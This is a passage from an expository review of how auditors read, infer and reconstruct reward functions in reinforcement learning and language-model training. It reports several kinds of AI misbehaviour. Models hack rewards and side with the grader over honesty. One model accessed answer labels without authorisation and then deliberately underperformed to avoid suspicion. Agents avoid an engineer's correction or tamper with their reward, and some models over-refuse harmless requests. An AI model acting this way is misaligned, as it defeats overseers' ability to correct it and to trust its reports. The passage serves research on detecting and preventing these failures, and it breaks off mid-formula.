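The explicit models handled new wording much better, but the implicit models did better when moved from chat to maths and code. This complicates Lin and colleagues' earlier finding, which came from tests on chat, summaries and question answering but not maths or code. Razin and colleagues don't explain the implicit models' advantage on maths and code, and they expect that factors other than wording also matter. On a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama model scored 55.4 and a leading explicit model scored 70.0. The two models were trained differently, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the reward type.

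An auditor could easily misread the paraphrase result. A low implicit reward for "That's right" means that training made this wording less likely, not that it taught the model to disagree. Testing several wordings of each answer would reduce the risk of this mistake, though in the experiment above almost all the paraphrases would have misled the auditor.

### Rewards from a checking program

For maths and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program. It might compare the final number with a stored solution, or run the language model's code against tests, and return 1 or 0. Developers then usually train the language model with GRPO or a similar algorithm. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

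A checking program is the most readable kind of reward. An auditor can read it line by line for loopholes before training starts. For example, if the program tests a sorting function on only three lists, a policy could earn full reward by hard-coding their sorted versions.

Reading the program doesn't show whether the policy used the loophole, because code that sorts properly earns the same reward. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, a problem that *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) also raises for safety audits of language models. A policy trained on a checker might have learned to solve the task, to pass whatever test it is likely to face, or to do something else that happened to earn the reward.

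The formula for the best policy allows a partial check. If every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong answer gets 0, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers to a prompt by the same factor. Suppose training has tripled the probability of a long correct answer and left that of a short one unchanged. With β at 1, the implicit reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher for the long answer. The checker doesn't score length, so the auditor has found a preference that isn't in the checker's code. This preference may not be a lasting goal, because training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, and the formula assumes a drift penalty that some developers leave out.

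### Inferring the reward of a detoxified model

Sometimes an auditor wants to know what a language model's training rewarded but doesn't have the reward model. Researchers have tried to recover the reward with inverse reinforcement learning, by looking for one that explains how the model's answers changed. They test their methods on models whose real reward they know.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to make two small language models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the originals, and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the original classifier. They had therefore learned to detect toxicity, but they can't be exact copies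 of the original reward if they outperformed it. The researchers had also sorted the outputs by toxicity first, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal wouldn't know what to sort by.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, don't sort the outputs, and they infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Their method has three stages:

1. The trained model and the original each complete the same prompt. The method treats the trained model's completion as the preferred one and fits a Bradley-Terry model. The reward is a weighted sum of features, which are averages of a language model's internal states. Each weight gets a range of plausible values.
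2. The data arrive in five rounds, and the distribution after each round becomes the starting point for the next. The auditor checks whether the ranges get narrower, and which texts have the most uncertain rewards.
3. The original model trains on the average inferred reward, to see whether it ends up behaving like the trained model.

They applied it to models trained to be less toxic and to models trained to be helpful:

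| Training goal | Language model | Chose the trained model's completion | Ranking of single texts (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 75.2% | 0.83 |
| Less toxic | Llama, 8 billion | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Helpful | Llama, 1 billion | 72.5% | 0.70 |
| Helpful | Llama, 8 billion | 72.9% | 0.70 |

The method worked better for toxicity, which often shows in individual words, than for helpfulness. A larger model improved the toxicity results but barely changed those for helpfulness.

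The third stage gives the best evidence that the inferred reward was usable. Training on the reward from the second round or later reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real classifier. Training on the first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

Bou and colleagues also report that five rounds narrowed the distribution much more than one. Their log-scale measure of its volume fell from −196 to −897. That drop is spread across the 2,048 features of the one-billion-parameter Llama, however, so the typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller. Accuracy at choosing between completions was almost the same, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. In exact Bayesian inference, splitting the data into rounds doesn't change the final distribution, so the narrowing must come from extra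 data or from the method's approximations. A narrow distribution could also still be centred on the wrong reward.

The uncertainty estimates did help with one practical task, identifying outputs affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had inserted into some prompts. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for an ordinary toxicity classifier. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. A high correlation is expected, because the variance of a weighted sum is calculated from the squared sizes of its features and so is already almost a measure of distance.

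The completions were only about 20 tokens long, with no further conversation, so these tests provide little evidence about goals that take many steps to pursue. The weights are also hard to interpret, because the auditor knows how much each of 2,048 numbers contributes but nobody has worked out what the numbers mean.

### Rebuilding the reward as a separate network

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network of about 98 million parameters. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and four from the original. The network scores all five and learns to pick out the trained model's answer:

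P(answer i came from the trained model) = exp(R(i)) / Σ exp(R(j))

The sum covers the five answers. With enough data and a flexible enough network, R approaches the log ratio that DPO's implicit reward equals when β is 1, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. The auditor can estimate R from samples of text, without the models' probabilities. The tools for explicit reward models also work on R, because it is a separate network that ends in one list of weights.

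Beigi and colleagues checked the method by training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on five known reward models in turn and reconstructing each one. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Both rewards ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way, and their top tenths of answers overlapped by 89% to 93%. The match was worst for ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives.

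Policies trained on the reconstructed rewards were hard to tell from the originals, with GPT-4 preferring their answers 46% to 49% of the time. However, when the researchers used DPO to copy the trained model directly, treating its answers as better than the baseline's, the copy was slightly closer (49.6%, compared with 48.1% for the reconstructed reward). A matching policy is therefore weak evidence that the reconstructed reward is accurate, and the direct comparison with known rewards is more convincing.

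They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features. To find those involved in reward hacking, they looked for features that added unusually large amounts to the scores of known hacked answers. For a model that wrote too much, they found 22 such features in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too many requests, they found 19, which covered refusal phrases, hedging and mentions of safety.

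Beigi and colleagues showed that these features mattered by changing the reward to penalise them in further training. The over-cautious model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. An auditor could use the method to repair a known failure, but it is less suited to discovering a new one because it needs about 100 to 500 examples of the failure to find the relevant features.

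Both reconstruction methods, like the implicit reward, capture only the difference between the original model and the finished one. If the original model already flattered users and preference training left this unchanged, an auditor would find that flattery had no effect on the inferred reward, even though the finished model still flattered users.

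## When an agent fails, does a readable reward show why?

By reading the reward, an auditor can find out whether an agent earned more by failing than it would have earned by doing the task properly. If it did, the reward is at fault. If it didn't, the auditor has ruled out one explanation and still has several left. Suppose the delivery robot keeps unloading at bay R, although its designers want it to use L. There are at least five possible causes:

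| Cause, with an example | What inspecting the reward can show | What it can't show | Test that separates this cause from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is wrong. Someone typed in the two bays' rewards the wrong way round. | The mistake itself, if the auditor checks the right cases | Whether the mistake caused this failure | Score the failed run and the run the designers wanted. The failed run earns at least as much. |
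| The transition model is wrong. The robot's map has the two corridors the wrong way round. | That the planner has the correct rewards | Where the agent expects its actions to lead | Replace the learned model with an accurate simulator and keep the reward. The failure disappears. |
| Optimisation fell short. The robot stopped exploring before it tried L. | That better behaviour would have earned more | Why training didn't find that behaviour | Train for longer, explore more, or start from other random weights. The failure disappears. |
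| The policy learned another goal that fitted training. L always had a blue door, and now R has it. | That the reward is right, and which other rules would have earned as much in training | Which of those rules the agent learned | Pull the possible goals apart in new situations. The agent competently pursues the wrong one. |
| The agent interfered with the reward signal. It knocks the parcel counter at R, which then records deliveries that never happened. | That the formula is right if its inputs are | Whether the inputs and recorded scores are genuine | Recalculate the reward from records the agent can't alter. The totals differ. |

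The scoring test usually takes the least effort, so it makes sense to run it first. A person has to decide which run was better, because an error in the reward can't be detected from the reward alone. A failure can also have more than one cause. For example, a robot with a slightly wrong reward may also have explored too little, and correcting either problem could be enough to send it to L.

### Driving rewards that favoured crashing

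Hand-written formulas are the easiest rewards to read, yet researchers have published some with serious mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car the higher total.

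It's easy to write such a formula by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while one that stays parked earns 0.

The other two reward functions ranked these trips correctly but still tolerated far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculated the probability of success, p, at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

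G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the total reward for a trip. If the crash penalty in the example rises to 100, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash halfway earns −95, so p is about 0.905. That means 9.5 successful trips for every crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres. The distance matches the penalty because driving 100 kilometres earns a reward of 100, which offsets the penalty for one crash. Although a penalty of 100 might look severe, a designer who wanted no more than one crash per million kilometres would need a penalty of a million.

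All nine reward functions allowed more crashes per kilometre than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

These two comparisons belong to a set of eight sanity checks. A third check looks for shaping that could change the best policy, and a fourth looks for loopholes that trained agents exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, rewards tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task.

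The incomplete descriptions help explain why nobody had noticed the flaws. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that ended a trip. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers, so even a simple reward formula could be unavailable to most readers.

Tuning a reward by trial and error can also hide mistakes. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until their agent behaved acceptably. An agent that drives badly may learn from a large crash penalty not to move at all, which gives the designer a reason to lower the penalty. The lower penalty then remains even if the agent improves. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty separately and using a smaller one only in early training.

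They were also confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Such a penalty could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. None of the eight shaped rewards they examined closely came with a separate statement of the true reward.

A flawed reward still might not explain a particular agent's crashes. Of those eight papers, only three reported the total reward their agents earned. Without that figure, readers can't easily tell whether an agent crashed because crashing earned a high reward or because it hadn't learned which behaviour earned more. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run with the unwanted behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and using the reward to score both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

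### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. This reward is correct, because the designers want the agent to get the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

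Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from cases where an agent exploits a wrong reward and scores highly on it, because these agents scored poorly on a correct reward. An auditor would have found no fault in the formula itself, but by also looking at the training levels could have seen that "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the end wall" would all have earned the same reward.

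A low score could also mean that the agent is just bad at the game. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent was heading for some square rather than following an arbitrary set of moves. The probability was above 0.999 when the agent went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck after starting from a new place. The calculation is impractical for large environments, so auditors there have to judge competence in other ways, such as checking whether the agent still avoids obstacles.

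The researchers let the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall to find out which wrong goal it had learned. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so its goal was closer to "go right" than to "reach the wall".

The critic, the network that estimates future reward during PPO training, instead assigned its highest values to positions beside the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. An auditor who read them could have discovered that something was wrong before the coin moved, but would also have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

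In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent made detours to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The reward for a key was zero throughout, so the formula again contained no sign of this habit.

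Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. There is no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game where the goal was to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

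### A model that predicts the wrong things well

A model-based agent can fail even when its reward is correct and its model looks accurate. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces such failures to a conflict it calls objective mismatch. The transition model learns to predict what happens next without regard to reward, but the controller then uses those predictions to earn reward.

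*Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy's overview, gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict the background of an image but leaves out small moving objects. Suppose each image has 64 × 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the ball in a game covers four of them. A model that puts the ball in the wrong place gets about eight pixels completely wrong, for a total squared error of 8. A model that places the ball correctly but makes every pixel 0.05 too bright has a total squared error of 4,096 × 0.0025, or about 10. Training would favour the model that misplaces the ball, although a planner could play much better with the other one.

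An auditor of that planner would find a low prediction error and a correct reward for hitting the ball. The auditor would do better to measure the error in the ball's position, or to give the planner the real game's transitions and see whether it starts to win.

In practice too, a model's prediction accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it, according to the survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). World2vec may be an example. It predicted latent states far better than DreamerV3 but failed at CartPole, although its lack of a reward predictor could also have contributed.

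*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, because its model can specialise in the situations the agent usually meets. The mismatch becomes more serious when the environment changes and the agent has to deal with unfamiliar situations. A failure straight after a change is therefore a good reason to test the transition model.

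Sometimes an agent fails because its reward predictor is wrong. DreamerV2, for example, kept overestimating a goal's reward after that reward had dropped. In such cases, reading the predictor is the quickest way to diagnose the failure.

### Is the training reward the agent's goal?

The CoinRun agents didn't pursue the reward they trained on. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we should usually expect this. Leike and colleagues hoped that understanding the reward function would tell us what the agent is optimising. If Turner is right, it won't for many agents.

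Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. A reward optimiser would press the button and leave the rubbish on the floor. Turner doesn't expect the robot to do this, because reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. While the robot was earning reward, its network was recognising rubbish and steering towards bins, so training strengthened those abilities. Training wouldn't have strengthened thoughts about the button unless the robot was already having them.

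Turner argues that selecting for agents that earn a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

Another objection is that some algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that the proofs assume thorough exploration. An agent in the real world can't try every action, and an agent that has never pressed the button has never been rewarded for pressing it. He concludes that designers should ask what behaviour each reward will strengthen, and stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

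The first commenter on the essay agreed that learned policies probably aren't pure optimisers of anything, but was sceptical of the particular departures from optimisation that Turner described. Other critics objected that he had ignored planning. A commenter on the later post *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* pointed out that tree search does maximise reward directly, and that agents like AlphaGo combine it with networks that learn from the search. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points. He had already added a note to the essay in September 2023 saying that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

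Specifying the type of agent narrows the disagreement. MuZero adds up predicted rewards when it compares moves, so "it optimises predicted reward" literally describes part of how it works, and an auditor who reads its reward predictor sees something the search uses. A PPO agent has no reward predictor, and its training reward is better evidence of what training strengthened than of what the agent is trying to achieve.

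Turner also made two concessions that matter for language models. The first was that if an agent trains on many unrelated tasks, thinking about reward might help with all of them, while a maze-solving skill helps only with mazes. The second was that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

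### Language models that side with the grader

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains that some researchers expect those thoughts to spread because seeking reward is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning. This goal is hard to detect, however, because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

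In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader or OpenAI's leadership by changing what the models believed each preferred. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows the leadership should break more promises in the swapped version, and a model that follows the grader should break fewer.

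The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run focused on capabilities, without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader, the late one much more strongly. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, using trivial preferences such as double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the style they believed the grader liked, while their choices between other authorities changed little. The strength of the trend varied across tests.

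The gaps between the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the documents had side effects. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than before, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

Training a model to cheat also made its behaviour more sensitive to beliefs about the grader. In tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, these beliefs shifted behaviour by an average of 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 points in a version trained to hack its reward.

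When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 usually gave up the task to keep its promise, as a reward optimiser would. This doesn't show that o3 values reward for its own sake, and Turner thinks it unlikely that it does. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, even if it seeks reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. But the results weaken the expectation that agents trained on reward make decisions without considering reward, at least for language models trained on many tasks.

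An auditor of the late version of o3 would need to know what the model believes the grader rewards. The reward function doesn't contain that information, and the researchers changed the model's behaviour a great deal by changing only that belief. Reading the model's written reasoning sometimes helps. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of cases and acted on the grader's preferences in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of cases they acted on those preferences without mentioning the grader.

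Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't a reliable test either. Some models recognised the set-up as a test, and one chose what users wanted because it expected the graders to reward that.

### Traits the reward never mentions

Reward can also make a habit more common when neither the formula nor the model's beliefs about the grader mention it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For GRPO, the basic idea is that

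change in how common a trait is ∝ covariance of the trait and the advantage

In the earlier example of GRPO, the two right answers to a maths question had an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1. Suppose both right answers and one of the wrong ones end with a confident remark. Count this trait as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Because the advantages average zero, the covariance is the average of trait times advantage, which is (1 + 1 − 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Training will therefore make confident remarks more common, although the checking program scores only the final number. If all four answers had ended with a confident remark, the covariance would be 0 and training would not make such remarks more common.

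The paper first tested this on a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on each action's quality, and the researchers set how strongly a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation closely matched both changes. The trait couldn't spread if no available action had it, however well it would have been rewarded.

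If auditors can query the reward, they can sample answers from the language model before training starts, score them, and look for traits that tend to accompany high scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions of this kind. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning predicted what would happen fairly well, but adding its average advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

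The same report uses how widely scores vary within a group of answers to predict how much each part of the reward will rise. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* approaches the problem with a causal graph. For a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and for a reward model's approval, the graph includes whatever could lead to passing the tests or getting approval. The graph can suggest explanations for a failure, but someone still has to estimate how likely training was to produce each one.

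Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe a more general method in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They aim to find which pressure causes a bad trait so that developers can remove the cause. They checked the framework on several training set-ups and models.

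An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks were varied enough. The variety needed followed roughly a power law.

If real training works the same way, developers may not be able to rely on variety, which fixed the problem in the CoinRun agents. Moving the coin around stops "go right" from being a winning strategy, but "work out what earns reward here and do that" still works. Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that a language model that competently seeks reward can score as well as one with the intended goal, so adding more situations to training may not distinguish them.

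### What to record during training

Most of the tests in the table need more detailed records than a total score. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends saving each component of the reward and the whole trajectory, including everything the model wrote, the tools it called and what they returned. These records are needed because a model that games its reward raises the total, so the total alone can't reveal the gaming. The recommendation comes from training runs on one or a few GPUs, not from an experiment comparing auditors with and without such records.

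A reward split into separate components can often show why an agent fails. Suppose an agent that fills in web forms earns points for completing each field and for submitting the form. It might fill in the same fields repeatedly and never submit anything. Its total reward would rise, but a chart of the components would show many points for fields and none for submission. Verma suggests awarding field points only when the task succeeds or a program confirms that the fields hold the right values. But requiring success gives an agent almost nothing to learn from until it sometimes succeeds, so Verma suggests a looser rule early in training.

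Verma also recommends testing the reward code on hand-made examples of good, bad and nearly correct answers before training. On a training chart, a bug in the reward looks the same as a failure to learn, so this test helps separate a wrong reward from poor optimisation before either has wasted much computation.

The records should include the version of the reward code and flags for answers that were cut off or that the program couldn't read. If someone later finds a mistake in the reward, they can rescore the old answers without repeating the run. Saving everything takes a lot of space, so Verma keeps full records for evaluations and, where necessary, only a sample for training.

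A reward's components can also look normal when an agent has cheated. Højmark and colleagues cite a case, reported by Anthropic, in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Splitting that score into parts would not have exposed the cheating. To detect it, an auditor would need a record of which files the model had opened, stored where the model couldn't change it.

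## Is it safer to build an agent around an explicit reward?

Good records help people explain failures after they happen. Some researchers would rather prevent failures by making the objective a separate part of the agent and having a planner refer to it before every action. Their argument has three premises.

One argument for an explicit reward is that developers can check it before the agent acts. Knox and colleagues showed that this can work for hand-written formulas when they checked rewards for driving. Large learned rewards are harder to check, because a test covers only the cases somebody thinks of.

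Another premise is that developers can correct the objective without retraining the whole agent. This has held only partly for trained agents. A planner that searches to the end of the task can respond to a correction immediately, but DreamerV2 needed further training.

The last premise is that an agent can use the objective to judge predicted futures, and so reject a harmful plan without trying it. Researchers have tested a version of this on language models that operate computers. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts where an action could lead and checks the prediction against a written safety policy. The guardrail made the agents safer, but it was limited by the quality of its reasoning and of the policy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety. Letting predictions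 constrain the agent's actions helped in some settings, but it cost much more to run and could reduce the number of tasks completed.

### Why an agent might tamper with its reward

In reinforcement learning theory, the mechanism that issues rewards is outside the environment, where the agent's actions can't affect it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a real agent's rewards is part of the world the agent acts in. A capable enough agent could therefore alter the mechanism to increase its reward, which researchers call reward tampering. The paper cites evidence that leading AI models can already do weak forms of this in scenarios that researchers set up for the purpose.

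A robot that tampers with its reward changes the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. This differs from exploiting a loophole in a badly written reward, which leaves the function unchanged.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a remedy called current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts future states and scores them with the reward function it has today. If it is choosing at step k, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums over the future steps t:

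Standard agent: Σ Rₜ(sₜ)

Current-reward agent: Σ Rₖ(sₜ)

Rₜ is the reward function that will be in use at step t, and Rₖ is the current one. The remedy suits agents with an explicit reward and a model, because it requires the agent to apply a reward function to predicted states.

Suppose the delivery robot can spend one move at a keyboard by the junction, raising the reward for unloading at R from 8 to 100. A standard planner predicts the reward it will receive. It values editing, turning right and unloading at 0.81 × 100 = 81, and going left immediately at 9, so it edits the reward. A planner that uses the current reward function scores the same plan at 0.81 × 8 = 6.48. It scores editing and then going left at 8.1, because the edit takes a move and gains nothing. Going left immediately still scores 9, so this planner does that.

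### When people want to correct the reward

The same reasoning can lead the robot to avoid a correction. Suppose the designers want parcels at R, but someone swapped the 10 and the 8 by mistake. An engineer in the main corridor will swap them back when the robot passes. The robot can reach the junction in one move by the main corridor, or in two by a back corridor that avoids the engineer.

Its choice depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour:

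| Planner | Value of the main corridor | Value of the back corridor | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the correction to change its later choices | It will unload at R: 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 | It will unload at L: 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | It avoids the engineer and goes to L |
| Plans as if today's reward will always guide it | It plans to unload at L: 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 | It plans to unload at L: 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 | It meets the engineer, gets the new numbers and goes to R |

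Everitt and colleagues call the first planner "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. The TI-ignoring robot accepts the correction only because the engineer happens to be on its route. If the back corridor were shorter, the robot would take that instead and keep the wrong numbers. It would also do nothing to protect its reward from an accident or a vandal, so designers have to decide whether accepting corrections matters more than protecting the reward.

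Model-free agents may differ in the same way. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of Sarsa take account of later changes, while Q-learning ignores them. Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the action with the highest Q-value.

Another design treats the intended reward as unknown and people's corrections as evidence about it. A robot built this way would first visit the engineer to find out which bay is right. But its designers must specify how corrections relate to what people want. If they get this wrong, the robot may dismiss a genuine correction. It could also seek information in harmful ways, such as forcefully interrogating people.

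Even the TI-ignoring planner could have a reason to tamper if certain assumptions fail. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might otherwise edit its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Auditing could create a similar incentive. If an auditor switches off robots whose rewards look wrong, a robot could gain by changing the numbers the auditor reads.

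Using today's reward function also doesn't stop an agent from falsifying the function's inputs. If the robot earns reward for parcels in its camera's view, it could tape a picture of parcels over the lens. One solution is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs, since a robot that knows about the picture needn't believe the parcels are there. The reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly, which could be hard if they are latent states like Dreamer's.

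### A test of the idea on trained agents

Everitt and colleagues worked out what ideal planners would do but didn't train any. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) note that earlier work on the idea included no practical evaluation. They built a version for two existing model-free learners, TD3 and DDQN (a neural-network form of Q-learning).

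When the agent receives a reward that its reward model didn't predict, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the original agent's current reward model and Q-values. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards that experience.

In one game, flipping a switch makes rocks worth 10 each, but the designers still want the agent to collect diamonds. The method discards experiences of pushing rocks after the switch, because learning from them leads to behaviour that the current reward model scores lower. Across four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. Agents using the method did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

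The researchers also tried freezing the reward model and skipping the screening. This worked just as well in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where the frozen model was wrong. In one run, the agent's predicted return rose far above any return it could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed.

This supports judging changes by current values, but it doesn't test the planner that Everitt and colleagues describe, because the method screens what an agent learns from, not the actions it plans. The method needs some early experience free of hacking, and in most of the tasks it used the true transitions to simulate the two copies. It can't detect a mistake that the reward model already contains.

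The experiments also didn't include people correcting a wrong reward. The method might well resist such corrections, because a reward model that prefers L gives a low score to an experience that teaches the robot to prefer R. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

### LeCun's planner with a cost module

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of AMI Labs, proposes building the whole agent around a planner. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a world model that predicts the results of possible actions and an "actor" that searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The cost module combines a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which measures immediate problems such as damage to the agent or a broken rule of behaviour, with a trainable critic, which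 predicts future intrinsic cost.

In a 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun divided the objective into a task objective and guardrail objectives, which apply to the predicted states along the way. He advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of this kind of planning, except to adjust the world model or critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. LeCun (2024) had described the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning."

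A guardrail can be a strict limit. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a planner that considers only action sequences whose predicted safety cost is below a threshold. Suppose a robot's short route is worth 9 and has a 5% predicted chance of hitting someone, while a longer route is worth 8.1 and has a 0.1% chance. With a limit of 1%, the robot takes the longer route. If the designers instead subtract a penalty for each expected collision, the penalty must be more than about 18 for the robot to choose the longer route. Neither method helps if the world model wrongly predicts a 0.1% risk on the short route.

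*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, argues that accurate predictions alone don't establish that an agent is safe, because errors can also enter through its observations, its evaluation of outcomes or the way it carries out a plan.

Making the intrinsic cost unchangeable would prevent the agent from editing it, but would also make it harder for developers to correct a mistake. LeCun's design still lets another module, the configurator, adjust the cost module for each task, so an auditor would have to check the configurator too. The Brown lecture includes results for robots planning towards a target state, but no experiment on whether guardrail objectives keep an agent safe.

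### Putting adjustable models inside the policy

Engineers already use a similar planner, called model predictive control, to run machines and industrial processes. *MPCritic* (2025) describes a version for reinforcement learning that scores an action by

Q(s, a) = the lowest possible value of [Σ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) + V(x_N)]

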